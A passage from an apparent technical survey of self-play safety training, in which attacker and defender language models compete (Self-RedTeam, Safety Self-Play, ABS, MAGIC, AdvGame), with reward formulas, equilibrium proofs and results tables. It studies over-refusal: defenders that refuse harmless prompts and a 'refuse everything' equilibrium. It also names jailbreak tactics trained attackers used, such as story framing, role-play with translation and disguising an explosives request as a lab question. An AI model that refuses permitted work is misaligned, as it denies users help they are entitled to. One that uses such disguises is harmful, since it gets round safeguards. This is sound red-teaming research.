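SPAG, the method based on Taboo, played all of a round's games before changing any weights. Self-RedTeam plays a small batch, updates the model, and uses the new weights for the next batch. The attacker therefore always faces a nearly current defender. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, is a relative of PPO that does without a second network to predict rewards. Leaving aside the KL penalty, it compares each player's reward with that player's own average:

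$$A_P = \frac{R_P - \mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

Here $P$ is either role, and $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ are the mean and standard deviation of that role's rewards in the batch. The developers found it particularly important to calculate both separately for each role. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the attacker wins 10% of its games. Its mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a win has an advantage of +3 and a loss about −0.33. If both roles shared one mean and standard deviation, the advantages would be +1 and −1, and the attacker's rare wins would count for much less.

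Training for safety alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The full method therefore adds supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts. The starting model answered these prompts, then wrote a line of reasoning for each answer. A run lasts 200 steps and takes two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. No stronger model writes attacks or answers, but the judge and the starting requests come from outside the game, and four of the five starting models had already undergone safety training.

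### How much safer the models became

The developers trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. They tested safety with 11 fixed sets of prompts and three methods that adapt their attacks to the model. The table shows, before and after training, the attack success rate on two sets of harmful prompts and the share of harmless prompts that the model answered on two others. The disguised prompts come from WildJailbreak and resemble jailbreaks. XSTest contains plain questions that only sound dangerous.

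| | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | HarmBench attacks succeeding | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
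| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

The developers' headline claim is a safety improvement of "up to 95%". That figure matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Llama already refused most of those requests, so the large relative improvement was an absolute drop of only 6 percentage points. The average relative improvement for the four ordinary models was 33% to 45%.

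Over-refusal on disguised prompts rose substantially in the Llama model that had started without refusals and slightly in the others. On XSTest, the four ordinary models answered more harmless questions than before. Knowledge scores on MMLU barely changed, but all four lost 6 to 9 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

Self-RedTeam training helped Qwen2.5-7B resist some adaptive attacks more than others. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded 18.5% of the time against the trained model, down from 30.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, succeeded on 80% of the harmful goals it tried, down from 88%. This gain may be smaller because Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges.

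#### Did the model learn safety or the judge's habits?

A defender trained with WildGuard as the judge could learn to satisfy it without becoming safer, and the tests might miss this because WildGuard also scored some of them. The best evidence against this comes from a training run with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. The resulting model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of the 11 fixed tests, even though the tests were scored the same way. The adaptive attacks also used other judges, including GPT-4o, and their success rates fell.

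Wen and colleagues retested the released Qwen models with Qwen3Guard as the judge and confirmed a large improvement on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate against the 7B model fell from 70.1% to 44.2%. But on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that assign the model an unrestricted persona, the rate barely changed (32.7% to 32.3%), whereas Self-RedTeam's developers had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that the 7B model answered fell from 94.0% to 90.4%, where the developers had reported a rise. The released models may differ from those in the 2026 version, and Wen and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Still, whether over-refusal on XSTest fell seems to depend on who measures it.

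### What the live opponent adds

The most useful ablation replaces the live attacker with a fixed set of prompts and keeps the supervised fine-tuning.

| | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding: fixed / live | HarmBench attacks succeeding: fixed / live | Disguised harmless prompts answered: fixed / live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
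| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 8.4% / 6.4% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 94.1% / 93.6% |
| Llama, refusals removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 26.0% / 22.1% | 89.4% / 80.6% |

Training with a live attacker made all five models safer on WildJailbreak, but the game's starting requests came from the same dataset. On HarmBench, three models became safer and the other two barely changed. All five also answered fewer disguised harmless prompts, so part of the safety gain may come from the models refusing more readily. The results support using a live attacker, but much less strongly than the comparison with untrained models suggests.

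The value of hidden reasoning depends on the model. The 14B Qwen model trained without hidden reasoning or supervised fine-tuning resisted attacks better than the one trained with the full method. Only 30.8% of WildJailbreak attacks and 3.1% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against it, and its conversation score was nearly the same. It answered 94.8% of disguised harmless prompts, about two points fewer. Llama did much worse without the reasoning, answering only 52.8% of those prompts. Self-play with reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding supervised fine-tuning raised it to 93.6%.

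The supervised fine-tuning raised the 14B model's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval from 21.0% to 38.1%, but it also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

#### The variety of attacks

An attacker trained against a frozen defender kept producing variants of the same few prompts, even when it started from very different requests. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from this attacker and about 250 from Self-RedTeam's using a published list of 35 tactics. Placing the request inside a detailed story accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker trained against a frozen defender, while Self-RedTeam's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

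This is good evidence that a live defender reduces mode collapse, but the attacker still used few tactics, with five of the 35 accounting for about 99% of its attacks. The reported 17.80% rise in diversity, measured by how far apart the attacks are in meaning, is apparently relative to the attacker trained against a frozen defender. Relative to the same model before training, the rise was about 4%.

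The developers also cite perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on Self-RedTeam's attacks and 8.62 on its own attacks. They take the higher perplexity as evidence of new strategies, but clumsy or rambling wording can also raise it.

Sharing weights sometimes made the attacker refuse to attack. In a sample from late in training, the Llama attacker refused about 25% of its rewriting tasks, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. Training the two roles also produces conflicting updates to the shared weights, which is the main argument for giving each role its own weights.

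### The safety theorem

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about where the game could end. Let $r(y_A,y_D)$ be the defender's reward when the attacker sends prompt $y_A$ and the defender replies $y_D$. An unsafe reply scores −1, and every safe reply scores zero or more. The players compete over the average reward:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A,\pi_D),\qquad V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\sum_{y_A}\pi_A(y_A)\sum_{y_D}\pi_D(y_D\mid y_A)\,r(y_A,y_D)$$

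According to the theorem, at any Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $y^0$. An attacker that sends only $y^0$ would reduce the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could earn at least zero by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

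The argument is valid, but it relies on several assumptions that training may not meet:

- **Convergence.** The developers state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. After training, 37.2% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against the 14B model.
- **A correct judge.** In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge gives the reply a score of at least zero. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, the defender can produce it at equilibrium.
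- **An unrestricted attacker.** The proof needs an attacker that can send any prompt at all. The trained attacker rewrites the requests it receives, must stay on topic, and has a KL penalty that keeps it near the starting model.

The extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting also break the zero-sum structure. The developers argue that these rewards can be treated as limits on which strategies each player may use. They say the theorem would then apply "verbatim", covering every attacker within those limits.

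This isn't quite right, because the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, and their limits also forbid refusing harmless requests. The proof still works if some permitted defender refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one, but that is a much stronger assumption than that a model can always refuse.

### A defender that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it is safe by the theorem's definition. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that such a defender can also be part of a Nash equilibrium, assuming that refusing always scores zero and that the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can score above zero.

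In a small game that illustrates this, the attacker chooses between one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt. The defender gets 0 for a refusal, +0.5 for a helpful answer to the harmless prompt, and −1 for an unsafe answer. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score.

| Defender's strategy | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the harmful prompt, answer the harmless one | 0 | +0.5 |
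| Answer everything | −1 | +0.5 |

If the attacker always sends the harmful prompt and the defender refuses everything, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker can't gain by switching prompts, because it receives 0 for either one. The defender's reward would also stay at 0 if it became willing to answer the harmless prompt, because that prompt never arrives.

The useful defender in the second row is also in equilibrium with the same attacker, with a reward of 0. La Malfa and colleagues call this kind of defender an oracle, since it gives the best possible reply to every prompt. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same average reward, so we can't tell from the reward alone which of the two defenders training has produced.

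Over-refusal occurred in one of the Self-RedTeam paper's comparison models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with latent adversarial training, which interferes with a model's internal activations to make it more robust. Its attack success rates fell sharply after this training, but it answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions.

### Requiring a best reply to every prompt

The useless equilibrium survives because a Nash equilibrium doesn't test the defender on prompts that never arrive. Wen and colleagues use a stricter definition for games in which one player moves first, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender's reply must be the best available for every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it:

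$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A,y_D)\big]\quad\text{for every } y_A$$

The attacker, in turn, chooses the prompts that work best for it against those replies. In the small game, the defender gets 0.5 for answering the harmless prompt and 0 for refusing it, so a defender that refuses everything fails the test, which leaves only the second row.

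The stricter definition also gives a stronger safety guarantee. Wen and colleagues point out that because a language model chooses its replies at random, Self-RedTeam's theorem covers only the average value of those replies. Suppose a third prompt can receive either a helpful reply worth 0.5 or an unsafe one worth −1. A defender that gives the unsafe reply a third of the time averages zero, and the equilibrium still holds if the attacker never sends this prompt.

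Wen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero, so the best available reply also scores at least zero. If the defender sometimes gave a worse reply, it could raise its average reward by giving the best one instead. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender gives to any prompt is therefore a best one, and so is safe.

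No training run can check every prompt, so this definition can serve only as a goal. A more practical remedy is to ensure that the defender receives some harmless prompts. In the small game, suppose a share $q$ of the prompts is harmless, regardless of what the attacker would prefer. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, while the useful defender scores $0.5q$, which is higher for any $q$ above zero. If half the prompts are harmless, the useful defender scores 0.25 and a defender that answers everything scores $-0.25$.

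In Self-RedTeam, the program rather than the attacker chooses the starting requests, and half of them are harmless. The defender also loses when it refuses a harmless request, whereas La Malfa and colleagues assume that a refusal always scores zero. If the defender lost 0.5 for refusing the harmless prompt in the small game, an attacker could gain by sending that prompt to a defender that refuses everything. The useless equilibrium would then disappear even if the attacker were free to choose the requests.

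The objection therefore applies more to the theorem's simplified game than to the trained system. None of the trained models came close to refusing everything, which supports this. But no ablation removed the harmless prompts, so the experiments don't measure how much those prompts contributed.

### Safety Self-Play: replaying past failures

A live attacker moves on to new tricks, and the defender may then forget how to resist the old ones. Safety Self-Play, which Wang and colleagues presented in January 2026, addresses this by storing failures and returning to them. It also uses one model in both roles. The attacker receives one of 5,000 harmful goals and writes a jailbreak, and the defender replies. A language model then scores the reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). With $S$ for the score, the rewards are

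$$r^{\mathrm{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r^{\mathrm{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}$$

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

When the defender's reward falls below a threshold, the program stores the attack. When the attacker's reward is too low, the program stores the goal that it failed to achieve. Each stored item $i$ then has a replay priority:

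$$\text{priority}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the model's latest reward on the item, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, and $c$ weights the second term. The text defines $N$ as the number of stored items, but the pseudocode describes it as the number of replays. The first term favours items the model still does badly on, and the second favours items the program has seldom replayed.

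With $c=0.5$ and $N=100$, for example, an attack with a reward of 0.1 and eight earlier replays has a priority of 1.26. An attack with a reward of 0.4 and no earlier replays has a priority of 1.67, so the program replays it first. After each replay, the program updates the attack's reward, and it discards the attack once the model does well enough on it.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models with six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average attack success rate over all six. It leaves out Vicuna-7B, for which the paper gives two different figures (5.1% and 10.1%) for the same attack.

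| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.7% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| Without one shared model | 6.2% | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| Without replay | 5.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Replay without the priority rule | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Full method | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Self-play without replay prevented most of the successful attacks. Adding replay reduced the remaining ones by more than half for Qwen and Llama, but only by about a fifth for Mistral. In this experiment, one shared model did better than separate attacker and defender models, contrary to what critics of shared weights would expect.

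The attacker improved as well. On HarmBench, its prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 59.0% of the time and against Claude 3.5 31.5% of the time. They succeeded nearly as often as those of Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety, and were about as varied. Both target models are now several generations old.

These low attack success rates don't show that Safety Self-Play is better than Self-RedTeam, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the two and test conditions vary widely between papers. PAIR's success rate against the undefended Qwen2.5-7B is 30.5% in Self-RedTeam's evaluation, 44.4% in Wen and colleagues' and 80.4% in Wang and colleagues'.

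Safety Self-Play also runs a greater risk of training a defender that refuses everything, because the method as described uses only harmful goals, for which a refusal always earns the highest reward. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the trained models refused 24% to 25% of safe prompts. The four other defences in the comparison had higher rates, but the paper gives no rate for the undefended models, so the effect of the training is unknown. The models also lost some general ability. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 79.5 to 72.6, and Llama's GSM8K score fell from 84.5 to 75.3.

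## Separate weights and separate aims for attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play each train a single set of weights to write attacks and resist them. Later projects give the attacker and defender separate weights, and one project also changes the attacker's objective. The main argument for separate weights is that training the two roles moves shared weights in different directions, so each role loses some of what it has learned whenever the other improves. La Malfa and colleagues, who also described the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything, formalized this argument.

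### One gradient for two roles

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the shared model and $r(y_A,y_D)$ the defender's reward when the attacker sends prompt $y_A$ and the defender replies $y_D$. The attacker's reward is $-r$. Policy-gradient training changes the probability of a text in proportion to the reward it earned, so adding the two roles' updates gives

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

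The first term in the inner brackets trains the reply and the second trains the attack. What they do depends on the sign of the reward:

| | Reward $r$ | Effect on the reply | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender resists | Positive | The safe reply becomes more likely | The prompt becomes less likely |
| The attack succeeds | Negative | The unsafe reply becomes less likely | The prompt becomes more likely |

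According to La Malfa and colleagues, the first case teaches the model to avoid prompts it already handles well, which makes it self-consistent but does not lead to stronger attacks. In the second case, they argue, the two updates conflict, and the model settles on a compromise that is weak in both roles. They conclude that the game needs two distinct policies.

The table doesn't show that the roles conflict, because two separate models would receive the same updates. Any attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns to drop prompts that fail. The roles conflict only if an update that changes one role's text also makes the other role worse at its task.

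Taken literally, the assumption of a single policy also implies that the model would learn nothing. The attacker's expected reward would be the negative of the defender's for every setting of the weights, so the two full gradients would cancel. The formula above avoids this because the defender's reward changes only the probability of the reply, and the attacker's reward changes only the probability of the prompt.

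The derivation also leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role to play. La Malfa and colleagues mention this in a footnote and treat it as a harmless simplification, but the instructions may already largely separate the roles. A model with one set of weights can learn to answer in French or German, depending on which the user asks for. It could likewise learn to be more deceptive when given the attacker's instructions and more cautious when given the defender's.

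#### What a measurement could settle

The cosine of the angle between the two roles' gradients would measure how much they interfere. If the gradients have equal length and their cosine is $c$, a shared step improves each role's own play by $1+c$ times as much as a separate step would. Neither role learns at $c=-1$, both learn as fast as they would with separate weights at $c=0$, and a cosine of −0.01 slows each role by only 1%. However, the gradients could conflict in particular layers or at particular stages of training even if the average cosine is near zero. The calculation also covers only a single small step, so it misses damage that builds up slowly.

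*The Attacker in the Mirror* compares two formulas rather than reporting this cosine. The formula for shared weights gives the change in the attacker's expected reward after a defender update, which depends on both gradients. The formula for separate weights shows that a defender update always raises the defender's expected reward. The comparison is uneven because the formulas measure different players' rewards. In a zero-sum game, the attacker loses whatever the defender gains, whether or not they share weights.

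The indirect evidence is mixed. Late in training, Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker refused about a quarter of its rewriting tasks, which could mean that the defender's training had made the attacker more likely to refuse. But Wen and colleagues found that Llama often refuses to rewrite harmful requests even before self-play, so these refusals may come from its original safety training. In Safety Self-Play, one shared model resisted attacks better than separate models did.

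Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give another reason to separate the roles. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, since writing a jailbreak is different from answering one. Still, anyone who obtained one model trained for both roles could give it the attacker's instructions, whereas a developer with two models can release the defender and keep the attacker private. Separate models have this advantage even if the two roles' gradients never conflict.

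### A small adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps one base model but trains a small add-on for each role. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

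Here $B$ has $k$ columns and $A$ has $k$ rows. The rank $k$ determines the number of trainable parameters, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the addition affects the model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

ABS attaches one adapter when the model attacks and another when it defends, so updating the defender's adapter leaves the attacker's unchanged. The roles still affect each other, because each learns from what the other writes. ABS uses the same requests, instructions and WildGuard judge as Self-RedTeam.

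#### Results at three sizes

La Malfa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and compared them with the Self-RedTeam versions. Each cell gives the figures for the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order.

| | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | HarmBench attacks succeeding | DAN attacks succeeding | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1% | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8% | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0% | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2% |
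| 7B | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6% | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6% | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3% | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4% |
| 14B | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6% | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3% | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6% | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8% |

ABS is clearly safer than Self-RedTeam at 3B, about level at 7B, and slightly behind on most of the safety tests at 14B. This may be because larger models have more room to keep two roles apart in the same weights, or because full fine-tuning damages a small model more than an adapter does. At 3B, Self-RedTeam averaged 67.1% on five reasoning tests, compared with 74.5% for the untrained model and 73.8% for ABS. Most of the drop from the untrained model came from a test of common sense, where the score fell from 69.9% to 50.3%.

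The paper also reports that the 7B ABS model answers more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the untrained model does (91.5% versus 91.2%). However, its main results list 88.4% for the ABS model, slightly below Self-RedTeam. The 91.5% figure matches the ABS model's score for refusing XSTest's harmful prompts, so it may have come from the wrong column.

#### Stronger attackers

The evidence for better attackers is more consistent. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the defender's replies gave substantial harmful help.

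| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS attacker against the untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS attacker against the Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The ABS attackers lead by 15 to 17 percentage points against the untrained model, and by 11 to 12 points when each method's attacker faces the other's defender. The first comparison is a fairer test of the attackers because both face the same opponent. In the second, a better ABS defender would widen the gap even if the attackers were equally good.

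Some of ABS's lead at 3B comes from basic competence. According to an analysis by GPT-5.4, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of writing the prompt. ABS attacks were also much longer at the two smaller sizes, averaging 233 tokens against Self-RedTeam's 59 at 3B and 251 against 90 at 7B, but the lengths were nearly equal at 14B (136 and 122). In one 7B example, the ABS attacker disguised a request about an explosive device as a laboratory question about a "controlled release of energy", and the defender began to explain how to build it. The Self-RedTeam attacker asked for an imitation bomb to cause panic, and the defender refused.

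These experiments don't isolate the effect of separating the roles. ABS also replaces full fine-tuning with adapters and uses different learning rates for the attacker and the defender. A fairer test would train one adapter for both roles and keep everything else unchanged, but the published results don't include that test.

#### Cost and collapse

ABS trains 1% to 3% as many parameters as the base model has, which saves a lot of memory but doesn't obviously save time. Training the largest adapter for the 14B model for 100 steps took about five hours on three H200 GPUs, while 200 steps of Self-RedTeam reportedly took two to four hours on four H200s.

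Some runs also failed. A 7B model with a rank-32 adapter was normal after 50 steps, but after 100 it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and its HarmBench attack success rate was 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues say that collapsed models typically produce a string of exclamation marks. If this one did too, the 98.4% figure includes nonsense counted as successful attacks.

#### Newer models and longer conversations

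*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applied separate adapters to newer models and to "mosaic" attacks, in which the attacker divides a harmful goal into questions that look harmless individually and asks them over several turns. The paper proves that a defender that remembers only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, be both perfectly safe and helpful. The same question may be harmless in one conversation but complete a harmful plan in another, and the defender may no longer remember the earlier prompt that reveals the difference.

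The researchers trained on malicious and harmless requests and held back 100 of each for testing. They then tested a trained attacker against the untrained defender, and an untrained attacker against the trained defender. The first three columns show how often the attacks succeeded.

| | Both untrained | Trained attacker | Trained defender | Harmless requests refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
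| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0% → 5.0% |

Both roles improved on all three models. The safety gains came with more refusals of harmless requests, especially on WildJailbreak, where the rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. For these two models, the judge was a frozen copy of the players' base model, so the players and the judge may share blind spots.

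The results show that separate adapters can work well on models much newer than Qwen2.5. The comparisons include only untrained models and models with separate adapters, so we can't tell whether shared weights would have done worse.

### MAGIC: two full models

MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues introduced in February 2026, gives the attacker and the defender their own complete models. It also prepares the attacker before the game begins, because an ordinary safety-trained model tends to refuse to generate attacks.

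#### Preparing the attacker

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues started with SorryBench, a safety test with 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 versions rewritten using 20 strategies, such as role-play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning that might lead from each plain request to its rewritten form. The researchers added 20,000 harmless requests that Qwen2.5-Max had rewritten to look suspicious. From these examples, the attacker learned to plan how to disguise a request and to write the disguised version.

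This makes MAGIC less self-contained than Self-RedTeam, in which no stronger model writes attacks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that what the attacker discovers later depends heavily on this initial training.

#### Taking turns

The second stage trains the attacker and defender in turn, using 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. While the attacker is frozen, it rewrites each request once, the defender writes several replies, and GRPO trains the defender towards the replies that score above the group's average. Then, with the defender frozen, the attacker writes several versions of each request, the defender answers each one, and GRPO trains the attacker towards the versions that worked best.

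Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, decides the rewards:

$$R_D = R_{\mathrm{harm}} + R_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad R_A = -R_D + R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The harm and refusal rewards favour the same behaviour as in Self-RedTeam, except that a controversial reply also counts as harmful. The format reward encourages the attacker to keep its reasoning hidden. Apart from the format reward, MAGIC is still a zero-sum game, so separating the weights does not require changing the players' aims.

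MAGIC's published reward has no term for preserving the meaning of the original request, so its attacker could gain reward by turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Self-RedTeam discourages this with an extra reward, and MAGIC's instructions may also discourage it.

#### Safety and over-refusal

The next table compares the untrained model, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, again in that order, with Qwen3Guard judging the replies.

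| | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | HarmBench attacks succeeding | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8% | 36.3 / 23.7 / 5.5% | 99.2 / 98.0 / 96.8% | 94.0 / 90.4 / 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 / 40.2 / 7.6% | 17.1 / 8.3 / 1.3% | 100 / 99.2 / 94.4% | 93.6 / 92.4 / 88.8% |

MAGIC has an advantage here because it also trained with Qwen3Guard as its judge. Wen and colleagues ran another set of tests on the 7B model with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gains were smaller. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each reply, was 44.4% against the untrained model, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC. For plain HarmBench requests, the rates were 25.6%, 19.4% and 13.4%. MAGIC still had the lowest rates, but the choice of judge accounts for some of its apparent lead.

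Attacks over several turns remained effective. X-Teaming tries ten strategies for each harmful goal, and at least one worked for 85.4% of goals against MAGIC, compared with 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 94.9% against the untrained model.

MAGIC preserved the general abilities of the 7B and Llama models without the extra supervised fine-tuning that Self-RedTeam needed. But the 14B model lost some conversational quality. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, while Self-RedTeam's rose to 42.5%.

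#### What the trained attacker contributes

Wen and colleagues also trained the 7B defender with parts of the method missing:

| | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
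| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without initial fine-tuning | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The full method allowed more WildJailbreak attacks to succeed than any other trained version, but it also answered the largest share of disguised harmless prompts. The version trained without an attacker did slightly better on XSTest and AlpacaEval but answered only half of the disguised harmless prompts. The versions with a frozen or unprepared attacker did worse than the full method on XSTest, AlpacaEval and the disguised harmless prompts. On this evidence, a well-prepared attacker that keeps learning helps the defender avoid refusing harmless requests that look suspicious, but it doesn't make the defender harder to attack.

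Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, but the defender then adapted, and further progress became harder for the attacker. In one example, the attacker combined role-play with a translation into French, which the researchers describe as a new combination. The experiment didn't include a version in which both roles shared weights, so the results can't establish how much MAGIC gained from using two models.

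### AdvGame: an attacker that doesn't want gibberish

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, also trains two full models, but it does not make the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's, because a reply can be bad for the defender without being what an attacker wants. For example, if the defender answers a request for bomb-making instructions with random characters, the reply is useless to everyone, but the attacker may still win in a zero-sum game.

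The table below gives invented scores for three replies to a harmful request. The defender is supposed to write a good deflection, a safe reply that offers related, harmless information.

| Reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score, zero-sum | Attacker's score, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gains as much when the defender replies with gibberish as when it gives harmful instructions. If confusing the defender is easier than deceiving it, the attacker will learn to confuse it, and the defender will get little practice against real jailbreaks. In AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to disguise one kind of request as the other.

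How much this matters depends on how the judge scores gibberish. AdvGame's judge checks for good deflections and helpful answers, and gibberish is neither. Self-RedTeam's judge checks for harmful content and refusals, so the defender gets some credit for gibberish and the attacker gains less from eliciting it. The ablations Paulus and colleagues summarise do not include a zero-sum version of AdvGame, which would test the argument directly.

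#### Comparing two replies instead of scoring one

Paulus and colleagues also replaced scores with comparisons. They argue that a language model scores single replies inconsistently but is better at choosing between two. Inconsistent scores give the players more errors to exploit.

For each original request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge first checks whether each prompt keeps the meaning of the original. It then chooses the better reply to each prompt from the defender's point of view. Finally, it compares the two prompts from the attacker's point of view, using the better reply to each, so an attack has to work against the defender's better attempt. A prompt that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that keeps it.

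Both players then train with DPO, the attacker on the pairs of prompts and the defender on the pairs of replies. Each uses its own starting model as the reference. The defender receives only the attacker's prompt and must infer from it whether the original request was harmful.

The models that write the prompts and replies use a running average of recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights. The average lags behind the latest weights, but this does little harm because DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote.

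#### A single equilibrium, with conditions

Paulus and colleagues argue that the KL penalties give their game exactly one equilibrium. The defender's best way of replying to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so one can find the defender's strategy first and then the attacker's best response to it.

This holds if the defender's strategy can depend on the original request. In practice, the defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and the same wording might disguise either a harmful or a harmless request. The defender's best reply then depends on which is more common, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. A single equilibrium also does not guarantee safety, because a KL penalty leaves some probability on every reply the starting model could give, including unsafe ones.

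#### Safety and usefulness

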